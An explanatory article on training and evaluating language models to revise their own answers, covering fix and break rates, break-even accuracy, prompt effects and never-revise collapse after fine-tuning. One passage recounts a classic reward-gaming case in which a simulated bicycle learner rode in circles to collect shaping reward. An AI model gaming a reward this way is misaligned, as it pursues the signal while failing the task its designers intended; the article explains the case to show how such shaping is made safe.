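# Rewarding language models for fixing wrong answers without breaking correct ones during revision

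## How is a revised answer scored?

Self-correction means having a language model revise an answer it has already given. A person or a program asks the model a question, then tells it to check its answer and change it if necessary. The revision may fix an arithmetic mistake, but it may also replace a correct result with a wrong one. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs more than others, can be used to encourage corrections and discourage harmful changes. Most of this work uses questions that a program can mark, such as mathematics problems with one numerical result, coding tasks that come with tests, and science questions with a fixed set of answers, because training takes a very large number of attempts and each one has to be marked.

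### Training by reward

A language model writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in a situation is called a policy, so here the policy is the model. A complete response drawn this way is called a sampled response. Two sampled responses to the same question usually differ, and sometimes their final answers do too.

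*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) uses an answer checker to assign each sampled response a number, called its reward. The reward is 1 if the model's result matches the reference answer, or if a program passes all its test cases, and 0 otherwise. The checker doesn't score the reasoning, so a lucky guess gets 1 and a sound derivation with a miscopied last line gets 0.

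Policy-gradient training samples responses, collects their rewards and adjusts the parameters so that the tokens of good responses become more probable and those of bad responses less so. "Good" has to mean good relative to something, and that something is the baseline, an estimate of the reward the model would get on the question anyway. The difference is the advantage:

advantage = reward − baseline

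Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and a larger advantage in either direction has a stronger effect. If a model already solves a question nine times in ten and the baseline is 0.9, another correct response has an advantage of only 0.1, while a wrong one has an advantage of −0.9.

Group-relative training, best known through GRPO (group relative policy optimization), computes the baseline from a group of the model's attempts at the same question. In *Confident First, Reflective Second*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this method to train a model that answers questions about videos and then re-examines the footage. They sample several responses to each question and subtract the group's mean score from each response's score to get its advantage. If six of eight responses are correct, the mean is 0.75, so each correct response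 has an advantage of 0.25 and each wrong one −0.75. Many versions also divide by the spread of the scores. If all eight responses get the same score, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update.

Training on rewards alone can move a model far from where it started, so most methods add a penalty for moving away. Kumar and colleagues subtract from the reward a multiple β of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model and a fixed reference model. The divergence measures how much the two models' token probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to the reference.

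### Two answers, one review prompt

In Kumar and colleagues' procedure, the model receives a problem and writes a first answer. It then receives a review prompt, which begins "There might be an error in the solution above" and asks for a rewritten solution. The prompt is the same whether or not the first answer contains an error. The model can see the problem, the first answer and the prompt when it writes its second answer.

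In one of the paper's examples, the model had to find the remainder when (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7. In its first answer, the model multiplied 4 · 6 · 8 to get 192 and wrongly gave the remainder as 1. In its second, it reduced the 8 to 1 before multiplying, got 24, and gave the correct remainder, 3.

During training, the checker scores the first answer as r1 and the revised answer as r2, each either 0 or 1. There is no checker once the model is in use. With one, the model could simply keep correct answers and retry wrong ones. Without one, it has to judge for itself whether its first answer needs changing, and the training rewards have to teach it to do this.

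Two marks, each right or wrong, allow four outcomes.

| r1 | r2 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A correct answer stays correct |
| 1 | 0 | A break: a correct answer becomes wrong |
| 0 | 1 | A fix: a wrong answer becomes correct |
| 0 | 0 | A wrong answer stays wrong |

Papers use different terms for changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) calls them helpful and harmful flips, and *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) calls them corrections and corruptions. The bottom row also includes cases where the model replaces one wrong answer with another, because both answers are marked wrong.

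Only fixes and breaks alter the accuracy. The revision gain, meaning second-answer accuracy minus first-answer accuracy, is therefore the number of fixes minus the number of breaks, divided by the number of problems. A single net figure of this kind is compatible with very different behavior. Zhang checked two open models on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. OLMo-3-7B had 533 correct answers before revision and 533 after, with no fixes and no breaks at all, because the procedure kept the first answer in 1,301 cases, 432 of them by default. Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 correct to 1,216. That is a loss of 0.3 percentage points, hardly distinguishable from OLMo's zero, yet the model had fixed 27 answers and broken 31. (Hundreds of the Phi reasoning traces ran into a length limit, so truncation may account for some of those flips.)

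When a paper publishes only the totals before and after revision, readers can usually work out only a range for the number of fixes and breaks. Reitich examined a published result for GPT-4 on 200 GSM8K problems, where one round of self-review lowered the number of correct answers from 191 to 183. The model must have made eight more breaks than fixes. Only nine answers were wrong to begin with, so it could have made 0 to 9 fixes and 8 to 17 breaks, and its fix rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. In a companion experiment, the procedure used the true answers to decide which responses to revise, and the number of correct answers rose from 191 to 195. Because correct answers were not revised, the model must have made four fixes and no breaks.

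### Shares of all problems and rates

There are two ways to turn these counts into percentages, and papers use both. One divides fixes and breaks by the number of all problems. The other divides each by the number of answers at risk: the fix rate ρ is the share of wrong first answers that the model fixes, and the break rate δ is the share of correct first answers that it breaks. Writing a for first-answer accuracy, the two are easy to convert:

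fixes as a share of all problems = ρ(1 − a)

breaks as a share of all problems = δa

The choice of denominator matters most when few of the model's first answers are right, or few are wrong. In Zhang's GSM8K run, Llama-3.1-8B broke 44 answers out of 1,319, or 3.3% of all problems. But only 230 of its first answers were correct, so its break rate was 19.1% (95% interval 14.2% to 24.3%). It also fixed 381 answers, and its overall gain of 25.5 points hides the fact that revision broke nearly a fifth of its correct answers.

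Kumar and colleagues define their transition metrics as shares of all problems. On 500 problems from the MATH benchmark of competition questions, their untrained model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, fixed 4.6% and broke 15.8%, so revision lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%. After training with their method, SCoRe, the model fixed 5.8% and broke 1.4%, so revision raised accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%. Training therefore raised the fix rate, the share of initially wrong answers that were fixed, from about 9.7% to 14.5%. It lowered the break rate, the share of initially correct answers that were broken, from about 30% to 2.3%. The improvement in fixing is larger as a rate than as a share of all problems because the trained model had fewer wrong answers to fix. The paper's summary sentence mixes the two measures, giving fix rates (14.5%, against 9.5% for the untrained model) alongside breaks as shares of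 all problems (15.8% falling to 1.4%). A reader could therefore mistake 15.8% for the untrained model's break rate, which was about 30%.

### When revision pays

With the two rates in hand, second-answer accuracy follows by counting. A correct second answer comes either from a correct first answer that survived, which happens on a share a(1 − δ) of the problems, or from a wrong one that the model fixed, on a share (1 − a)ρ. Adding and rearranging gives

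second-answer accuracy = a(1 − δ) + (1 − a)ρ = ρ + (1 − ρ − δ)a

and, after subtracting a,

revision gain = ρ − (ρ + δ)a.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, derived an equivalent formula, using a "confidence level" equal to 1 − δ and a "critique score" equal to ρ. As Reitich stresses, the formula holds exactly for any set of problems with both answers recorded. It requires no assumptions about how models behave.

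The gain is positive only when

a < ρ/(ρ + δ).

The right-hand side is the break-even accuracy. If a model gets 80 of 100 problems right at first, then fixes 20% of its wrong answers and breaks 10% of its correct ones, it makes 4 fixes and 8 breaks, and accuracy falls to 76%. Accuracy falls even though the fix rate is twice the break rate, because there are only 20 wrong answers to fix and 80 correct ones to break. The break-even accuracy for these rates is 0.20/0.30, or about 67%. On a harder set of 100 problems where the same model got 50 right at first, the same rates would give 10 fixes and 5 breaks, raising accuracy to 55%.

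Equivalently, ρ/δ must exceed a/(1 − a), which rises steeply with accuracy. At 75% accuracy, the fix rate must be more than 3 times the break rate; at 95%, it must be more than 19 times. Because the fix rate cannot exceed 100%, Reitich notes that at 95% accuracy no fix rate can make up for a break rate above 1/19, or about 5%. The invented model, with 80% accuracy and a 20% fix rate, would need a break rate below 5% for revision to raise its accuracy. If its first answers improved to 95% accuracy and its fix rate stayed the same, the break rate would have to be below about 1%.

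Measured rates support this. Yang and colleagues had models of that period answer GSM8K problems, then simply asked each question again. The table shows three of these models, with break-even figures calculated from the measured rates.

| Model | First-answer accuracy | Fix rate | Break rate | Break-even accuracy | Second-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 71.0% | 44.9% | 8.3% | 84.4% | 78.1% |
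| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% | 23.9% | 3.2% | 88.2% | 92.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.7% | 7.5% | 0.1% | 98.7% | 95.9% |

GPT-4 Turbo broke correct answers less than half as often as Llama3-8B but still lost accuracy because it had many more correct answers to break. Qwen2.5-72B rarely fixed wrong answers, but it almost never broke correct ones, so its accuracy rose slightly. Zhang's result for Llama-3.1-8B fits the same arithmetic, since its first-answer accuracy was 17.4%, far below the break-even of about 65%. That low starting point makes revision look better, and it is suspicious given that the older Llama3-8B reached 71%. It probably reflects how the question was asked as much as the model's ability.

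The same condition applies to more recent models. In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, Liu and Meng tested models up to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on three datasets. Only three models avoided a loss: o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, and o4-mini stayed level. All three had break rates under 0.5%. GPT-5 lost points. The 0.5% threshold describes those models on those questions and is not a general limit, since Llama3-8B gained seven points with a break rate of 8.3%.

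More accurate models may not be better at fixing their wrong answers. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer errors but deeper ones, in the setup or logic of a solution, which revision seldom fixes. In its sample, calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of a DeepSeek model's. The required ratio of fix rate to break rate rises with accuracy as a matter of arithmetic, and if the hypothesis holds generally, the fix rate falls at the same time. The evidence is thin so far, and some of it points the other way. In measurements by Yang and colleagues, Llama3-70B fixed 48.1% of its wrong GSM8K answers, slightly more than the weaker Llama3-8B.

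For a given model, ρ and δ also vary with the prompt. Yang and colleagues tried three prompts with Llama3-8B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Asking the question again gave a fix rate of 29.8% and a break rate of 14.0%. A prompt that stressed confidence lowered these rates to 8.9% and 3.9%, while one that told the model to look for errors raised them to 62.3% and 45.4%. With a first-answer accuracy of 62.3%, the formula gives a gain of 2.5 points for asking again, a gain of 0.9 for the confidence prompt and a loss of about 5 for the error-finding prompt. The prompts mostly changed how readily the model revised its answers. Raising ρ while lowering δ requires the model to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, and Yang and colleagues could hardly achieve that without further training.

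*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the fix and break rates stay constant when revision repeats. Accuracy then moves toward the break-even value, ρ/(ρ + δ), and each round multiplies the remaining gap by 1 − ρ − δ. The invented model would go from 80% to 76%, then to 73.2% and 71.2%, and settle at 67%. Starting from 50%, it would climb toward the same 67%. At that point fixes and breaks cancel out, so further rounds change which problems the model gets right but not its accuracy. In five-round tests, the measured accuracies followed the predicted curves closely, so constant rates seem a fair approximation for simple re-asking, at least over a few rounds.

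### Adding rewards without changing the goal

The simplest reward for the two-answer procedure is a final-answer reward, which is 1 if the second answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Fixing a wrong answer and leaving a correct one alone therefore earn the same reward. Designers can make the training signal more informative by adding rewards for intermediate events, which is called reward shaping. The model may then learn to collect the extra rewards instead of doing the task.

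In a classic case reported in 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learning program for riding a simulated bicycle toward a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The program rode in circles of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point, earning the reward each time it headed toward the goal. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides.

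Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found in 1999 a form of added reward that rules this out. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. (A state is whatever the policy has in front of it when it acts; for a language model, the text so far.) For each step from a state s to a next state s′, add the reward

F(s, s′) = dΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where d is a discount factor, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The theorem is that any policy that is best under the original rewards is also best under the shaped ones, and the other way round. It holds for every choice of Φ, even a foolish one. On the bicycle, with d = 1, riding toward the goal raises the potential and riding away lowers it by the same amount, so a full circle earns nothing.

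The reason is a cancellation. Over a whole episode, meaning one run of the task from start to finish, each intermediate potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. With d = 1 the added rewards sum to

Φ(final state) − Φ(starting state).

The policy cannot affect where it starts, so the starting term cannot favor one course of action over another. In group-relative training, every response in a group starts from the same question, so subtracting the group mean removes this term.

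The final term, however, depends on the policy, because the policy influences where the episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible end states. One has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. From a starting state with potential zero, and with d = 1, the shaped rewards are 110 and 1,000, so shaping favors the end state with no true reward. Setting the added reward for the last step to zero is not enough, since the same problem can occur one step earlier. Setting the potential itself to zero wherever an episode ends restores the guarantee, because the last step then cancels all the shaping reward added earlier.

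The guarantee covers which policies are best, but not which of several equally good policies training will reach, and one of those may have stopped revising altogether. In the two-answer procedure, the episode ends with the second answer, which is where a designer would want to add a reward for a fix. The theorem doesn't cover the progress bonus α(r2 − r1) that Kumar and colleagues add there, because the bonus leaves αr2 at the end of the episode, even though it looks like a difference of potentials.

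## Does asking a model to review its answer make it worse?

Asking a model to review its answer often makes the answer worse if the model hasn't been trained to revise and gets no outside information about whether the answer is right. In the best-known experiments, from 2023, accuracy fell on almost every test. Among later models, some small ones still lose many points of accuracy, several stronger ones stay about level, and a few improve.

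### The 2023 experiments

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-70B in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. GPT-3.5 answered 1,319 questions from GSM8K and 1,221 from CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. To save money, the researchers gave the other three models a random 200 questions from each. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also answered, from memory, 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one source.

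The model answered the question, wrote a review of its answer, and then answered again with the review in context. The researchers ran up to two rounds of review and revision. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they mostly kept the prompts of earlier studies, such as "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." This wording implies that the answer has problems. For GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, they used a more neutral prompt, which began "Assume that this answer could be either correct or incorrect."

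The models also ran at different temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly each token is chosen. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ran at temperature 1, while GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 ran at 0, where the software always picks the most probable token.

| Model | Dataset | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
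| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

After two rounds of review, every model scored lower on every dataset than with its first answers, but the size of the loss varied widely. GPT-4-Turbo lost a net three questions in 200 on GSM8K and two on CommonSenseQA, which could easily be chance. Llama-2 lost more than 25 points on both. GPT-3.5's score barely changed on GSM8K but halved on CommonSenseQA in one round. GPT-4's first-round result on GSM8K matches the one Reitich re-examined.

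Huang and colleagues also counted how the answers changed. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its answer 74.7% of the time. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to break a correct one than to fix a wrong one. It changed its answers more often on CommonSenseQA, where the wrong options tend to sound relevant, so a model looking for problems can easily switch to another option. GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo were more likely to keep their first answers, which limited the drop in accuracy.

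### How earlier studies had found gains

Two earlier methods, RCI and Reflexion (both from 2023), seemed to raise accuracy by having a model criticize and redo its own work. Huang and colleagues pointed out that both methods compared each answer with the correct one and stopped revising as soon as the model got it right. When they applied the same rule in their own tests, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, and GPT-4's rose from 49% to 59% on HotpotQA.

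A rule like this prevents the model from breaking correct answers, but on multiple-choice questions it also reveals much of the answer. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a program that crossed off each rejected option and guessed among the rest would fix half of its wrong answers within two rounds, a quarter in each. GPT-3.5 fixed about 57%, so most of its 14-point gain could have come from elimination.

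Other gains came from a weak first prompt. Self-Refine, also from 2023, had a model write sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts and then revise them to include any it had missed. It reported that coverage rose from 44% to 67%. But the first prompt didn't clearly require all the concepts, and only the feedback made this requirement clear. When Huang and colleagues moved the instruction into the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts at the first attempt, and revision lowered that to 75.1%.

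### Wording and randomness

The losses might come from the review prompt itself, since asking a model to look for problems suggests that there are some. To test this, Huang and colleagues tried three wordings on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, all at temperature 0. The mildest was "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation." With this prompt, GPT-4-Turbo ended one question below its original score on each dataset. Llama-2 did better on GSM8K than with the other two prompts, but still fell from 62% to 58% and then to 41.5%. On CommonSenseQA it dropped from 64% to 24%, then rose to 43%.

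According to the literature review in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), Dancheng Liu and colleagues argued in 2024 that models can improve their answers unaided if the prompts are fair and the temperature is zero. The GPT-4-Turbo results support only the weaker claim that these conditions can make revision nearly harmless for a strong model. Neither model gained accuracy with any of the three prompts. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because a review prompt adds no information about the question, but can still pull the model away from the answer it would give to the question alone.

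Randomness is another suspect. A second attempt can come out differently by luck, and some correct answers will break that way. But luck alone doesn't lower accuracy on average. Suppose the model has a probability p of getting a question right, and its second answer is simply a fresh attempt at the same question. Then

probability of a break = p(1 − p)

probability of a fix = (1 − p)p

Random variation between answers makes a fix and a break equally likely for every question, so the two cancel out over a large set. Some of the measured breaks are surely noise, but noise doesn't explain why breaks would outnumber fixes. Llama-2 had many more breaks than fixes at temperature 0, where there was almost no randomness.

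Extra attempts can help if the last one doesn't automatically replace the others. Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each GSM8K question nine times and took the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. Accuracy rose from 76.7% with a single answer to 88.2%. With the same number of responses, a debate in which copies of the model read and criticized each other's answers reached only 83.0%. So a revision method can improve on the model's first answer but still gain less from the extra computation than taking the most common answer would.

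### Finding a mistake and repairing it

Huang and colleagues considered judgment the basic problem, because a model that can't tell its correct answers from its wrong ones has no good way to decide which to change. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding mistakes separately from fixing them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written to five kinds of puzzle: sorting words, tracking shuffled objects, logical deduction, multi-step arithmetic and completing sequences of brackets. In one solution, the model had to put four words in alphabetical order and left one out at the fourth step. Annotators without special expertise marked the first wrong step in each solution and agreed almost perfectly, though a program did most of the marking for the bracket puzzles.

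Five models then had to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% overall. PaLM 2, checking its own solutions, never scored above 25%. When the models reasoned about each step in turn, they reported errors in many more of the solutions that had none. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each extra check adds a chance of a false alarm, which would explain how a thorough review can break correct answers.

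For the repair test, the researchers supplied the location of the mistake. PaLM 2 kept every step before it, rewrote the faulty step up to eight times until the step changed, and continued from there. For comparison, the researchers had it do the same from a randomly chosen step.

| Task | Fix rate, true location | Break rate, true location | Fix rate, random location | Break rate, random location |
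|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.1% | 11.8% | 15.6% |
| Shuffled objects | 43.9% | 6.7% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 11.4% | 21.6% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 0.0% | 10.6% | 8.9% |
| Brackets | 18.1% | 6.8% | 5.2% | 15.9% |

Knowing the location of the error raised the fix rate by at least 70% on every task and more than tripled it on brackets. Revision could still break correct answers because some solutions reach the right answer despite a faulty step, and rewriting that step can make the answer wrong. The break rates are rough because most tasks had only 45 solutions with correct answers, so each one changes the rate by about two percentage points.

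These results support the view that finding mistakes is a major obstacle, but PaLM 2 often failed to repair mistakes even when told where they were, leaving between 56% and 82% of its wrong answers wrong. The break-even accuracy for the shuffled-objects task is about 87%, and Tyen and colleagues calculate that a model starting at 99% would fall to 92.8%. That calculation assumes the much more accurate model would fix and break answers at the same rates as PaLM 2. Its break rate should be lower, because its correct solutions would probably contain fewer faulty steps.

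The mistake locations don't all have to be right. In simulations that mixed true locations with wrong ones, fixes outpaced breaks on most tasks once about 60% to 70% of the locations were correct. GPT-4's accuracy at finding mistakes, 52.9%, is a little below that. A much smaller model, trained to find mistakes on four tasks at a time and tested on the remaining one, beat PaLM 2 on four of the five tasks, but its best score was 37.7%.

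### Mistakes in the model's own text

A model may also overlook a mistake because the mistake is in its own text. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by placing the same error in two positions. In one version, the model's response already contains a wrong statement, such as "The answer is 3" to the question of what 1 + 1 is, and the model continues from there. In the other, the wrong statement is part of the user's message. Tsui defines the blind spot as

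blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's response ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A value of 0 means the position makes no difference, and 1 means the model never recovers from the error in its own response.

Across 14 open models without special training in long reasoning, the average blind spot was 64.5%. On GSM8K problems with an inserted error, the models reached the right answer 88.1% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 18.3% when it was in their own response. Even on trivial questions like the addition above, the figures were 91.0% and 49.9%. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of about 41%.

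Reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length before answering, had a small or negative blind spot. Tsui attributes the difference to training data. The median example in ordinary instruction datasets contains no words such as "wait" and "however", which often introduce a correction. In two large collections of reasoning traces, the median example contains 30 and 170 of them, respectively. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 of those traces shrank its blind spot by 76%, which is good evidence that the training data is a cause.

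It is less clear how much of the harm from review prompts this explains. Every test item contains an error, so the study measures only fixes. A model that reworked everything it read would score well, though it might break many correct answers in ordinary use. The inserted errors may also be easier to catch than a model's own. When Tsui gave models real model mistakes in the user's message, Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 9.9% of 274 and Qwen2.5-7B from 6.4% of 172. These two small models missed most of their own mistakes wherever the mistakes appeared. The test also includes no review prompt, and a request to look again might offset part of the blind spot.

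### Feedback from outside the model

Revision works better when the model learns something new before it revises. If a coding task comes with tests, for example, running them shows whether the program works, and the error messages help locate the fault. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey by Ryo Kamoi and colleagues, found no earlier work in which a prompted model successfully corrected its answers on general tasks using its own feedback. Revision worked well with reliable outside feedback, and large-scale fine-tuning could also make it work.

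Tie and colleagues compared Reflexion with and without external tools, averaging over nine models. With tools, accuracy rose by 3.4 points on GSM8K and 6.2 on MATH. Without them, it fell by 18.8 points on GSM8K and 10.1 on MATH. Tools may not fully explain these results. Reflexion's prompt tells the model that its previous attempt failed, which is a much stronger push to change the answer than a neutral request for review. The paper's sample transcript also includes a message confirming that an answer is correct, so at least some runs may have included information from the labels.

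### Newer models

The same benchmark, CorrectBench, includes RCI without correct labels, which is the closest of its methods to a plain review prompt, although its "find problems" wording is not neutral. Tie and colleagues drew about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. Averaged over the nine models, RCI raised accuracy by 5.9 points on the multiple-choice algebra problems of AQuA, 1.4 on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, and 0.5 on GSM8K. It lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on MATH, 1.1 on HotpotQA, 3.7 on CommonSenseQA, and 5.3 on the coding problems of HumanEval. Tie and colleagues describe more than half of the individual results as improvements, but their detailed figures show 29 gains and 34 losses.

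Even the gains are hard to interpret, because RCI starts by prompting the model to think step by step and the baseline doesn't. Tie and colleagues also tested step-by-step prompting without review, which is a fairer comparison. The table gives all three scores for six of the models.

| Model | GSM8K, baseline | GSM8K, step by step | GSM8K, with review | MATH, baseline | MATH, step by step | MATH, with review |
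|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79.1% | 97.4% | 93.5% | 70.4% | 74.9% | 69.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 90.6% | 95.9% | 87.1% | 78.2% | 60.1% | 76.6% |
| GPT-4o | 91.2% | 97.8% | 95.5% | 69.5% | 73.5% | 77.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.8% | 97.6% | 93.5% | 83.5% | 85.5% | 85.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.1% | 98.1% | 95.4% | 85.0% | 73.7% | 86.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 81.4% | 57.0% | 73.8% | 75.6% | 61.9% |

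On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 14 points higher with review than at baseline, but four points lower than with step-by-step prompting alone. Seven of the nine models did worse on GSM8K with review than with step-by-step prompting, and the average was 87.0% with review and 92.0% with step-by-step prompting. The MATH results show no such pattern. The strongest evidence for a real gain comes from GPT-4o, which with review beat the better of its two unreviewed scores by more than four points on MATH, AQuA and HumanEval.

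Differences of a few points mean little because the samples are small and the comparison has no error bars. Some scores also look wrong. QwQ-32B's 63.4% on grade-school problems and 19.9% on HumanEval are implausibly low for a reasoning model. Formatting or length limits probably explain part of this.

Tie and colleagues report separate fix and break rates only for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and only for methods more elaborate than a review prompt. In Chain-of-Verification, the model writes questions that check its answer, answers them independently and then revises. Claude's fix rate was 40.8% and its break rate 7.5%. With RARR, which searches the web for evidence, the rates were 47.1% and 4.5%, so outside information improved both.

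Claude's results with Chain-of-Verification fit the break-even condition.

| Dataset | Fix rate | Break rate | Break-even accuracy | Baseline accuracy | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 31.6% | 8.1% | 79.6% | 32.3% | +10.9 points |
| AQuA | 36.0% | 8.0% | 81.8% | 81.3% | +1.6 points |
| HotpotQA | 52.1% | 6.7% | 88.6% | 88.3% | +0.2 points |

On AQuA and HotpotQA, Claude's initial accuracy was almost exactly at the break-even point. On GPQA, its initial accuracy was far below that point and it gained much more, even though its fix rate was the lowest of the three datasets.

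Small open models can still lose a lot of accuracy when asked to review their answers. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Han, Di and colleagues, 2026) applied Self-Refine prompting to three of them before any further training and measured average accuracy over eight benchmarks. Qwen2.5-3B stayed at about 34%. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 43.6% to 38.4%, mostly because its score on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, dropped from 84.4% to 57.5%. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 24.7% to 8.6%, and its ARC score fell from 57.1% to 8.8%. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so many of its revised answers were probably in a form that the marking program couldn't read. Unreadable answers are still a failure for the user, but they aren't evidence that the model reconsidered its reasoning and got it wrong.

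Among stronger models, the effect has mostly shrunk to a few points in either direction, as in Liu and Meng's tests of models up to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models have since replaced those two and may behave differently. Tie and colleagues suggest that models with built-in checking leave less for a later review to correct because they catch many of their mistakes before giving a first answer. They use this to explain why DeepSeek-V3 gained so little from the methods they tried. They also conclude that DeepSeek-R1 improves consistently through revision, but they report only its unrevised scores.

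## Why does ordinary training teach a model to stop revising?

Because a review prompt alone often lowers accuracy, researchers have tried to train models to revise. The most direct methods tend to end in never-revise collapse, in which the model repeats its first answer with at most superficial edits, whether or not that answer is right. A collapsed model is better than many untrained ones because it doesn't break correct answers, but it doesn't fix wrong answers either, so generating a second answer wastes computation.

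### Supervised training on revisions

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example texts token by token. To teach revision this way, Kumar and colleagues built two datasets from Gemini 1.5 Flash's own answers to MATH problems and its revisions of those answers.

The STaR dataset follows a 2022 method that trains a model on its own successful outputs. It contains only the attempts in which the model turned a wrong first answer into a correct second one. The researchers ran three rounds of sampling, filtering and training. For the Pair-SFT dataset, they placed a correct response after a wrong one, as if the model had revised one into the other, and trained once.

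Neither dataset includes examples of the model keeping a correct answer, so the researchers extended each one with examples in which both responses are correct. The table gives fixes and breaks as shares of all 500 test problems, along with the fix and break rates calculated from those shares.

| Training data | First answer | Second answer | Fixes | Breaks | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
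| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| STaR, plus correct-to-correct | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Pair-SFT, plus correct-to-correct | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The STaR model broke more correct answers than the untrained one. Adding correct-to-correct examples nearly eliminated the breaks but also halved the fixes, for a net gain of two problems in 500. Pair-SFT did best. It fixed 27 answers, only four more than the untrained model, but broke 18 instead of 79, which accounts for almost all of its improvement.

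With correct-to-correct examples, the Pair-SFT model stopped revising. It fixed none of its 225 wrong answers and broke none of its 275 correct ones. Its final accuracy of 55.0% is still the highest in the table, so anyone choosing by final accuracy would pick this model.

A likely reason is that copying is much easier to learn than correcting. In a correct-to-correct example, the second response has the same answer as the first, so a model can predict it by copying. In a wrong-to-correct example, the model has to identify the mistake and then find the right answer. The zeros may exaggerate how far the model had changed, because Kumar and colleagues tested at temperature 0, where a model that gave its old answer a probability of only 60% would still repeat it every time.

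### Small edits and unfamiliar mistakes

Kumar and colleagues also measured how much the text changed between the two responses. They took the edit distance, the number of small changes needed to turn one text into the other, and divided it by their combined length. The untrained model sometimes rewrote large parts of its solution. The fine-tuned models made much smaller edits, and often made none.

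Edit distance doesn't measure whether a revision corrects an answer, because changing one digit can break a solution, while rewording all of it can leave the answer unchanged. The plain STaR model had learned to change less of the wording but not which answers to leave alone, and it still turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, on a quarter of the problems.

Fine-tuning on a fixed dataset also suffers from distribution shift, which means that the mistakes the model meets in use differ from those it saw in training. The Pair-SFT examples contain mistakes the model made before training, but training changes the mistakes it makes.

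To test whether the source of the first answers mattered, Kumar and colleagues tracked how well the Pair-SFT model corrected two sets of them, one written by the original model and one by the model in training. As training went on, the model got better at correcting the original model's answers, including slightly on problems outside the training set, but substantially worse at correcting its own.

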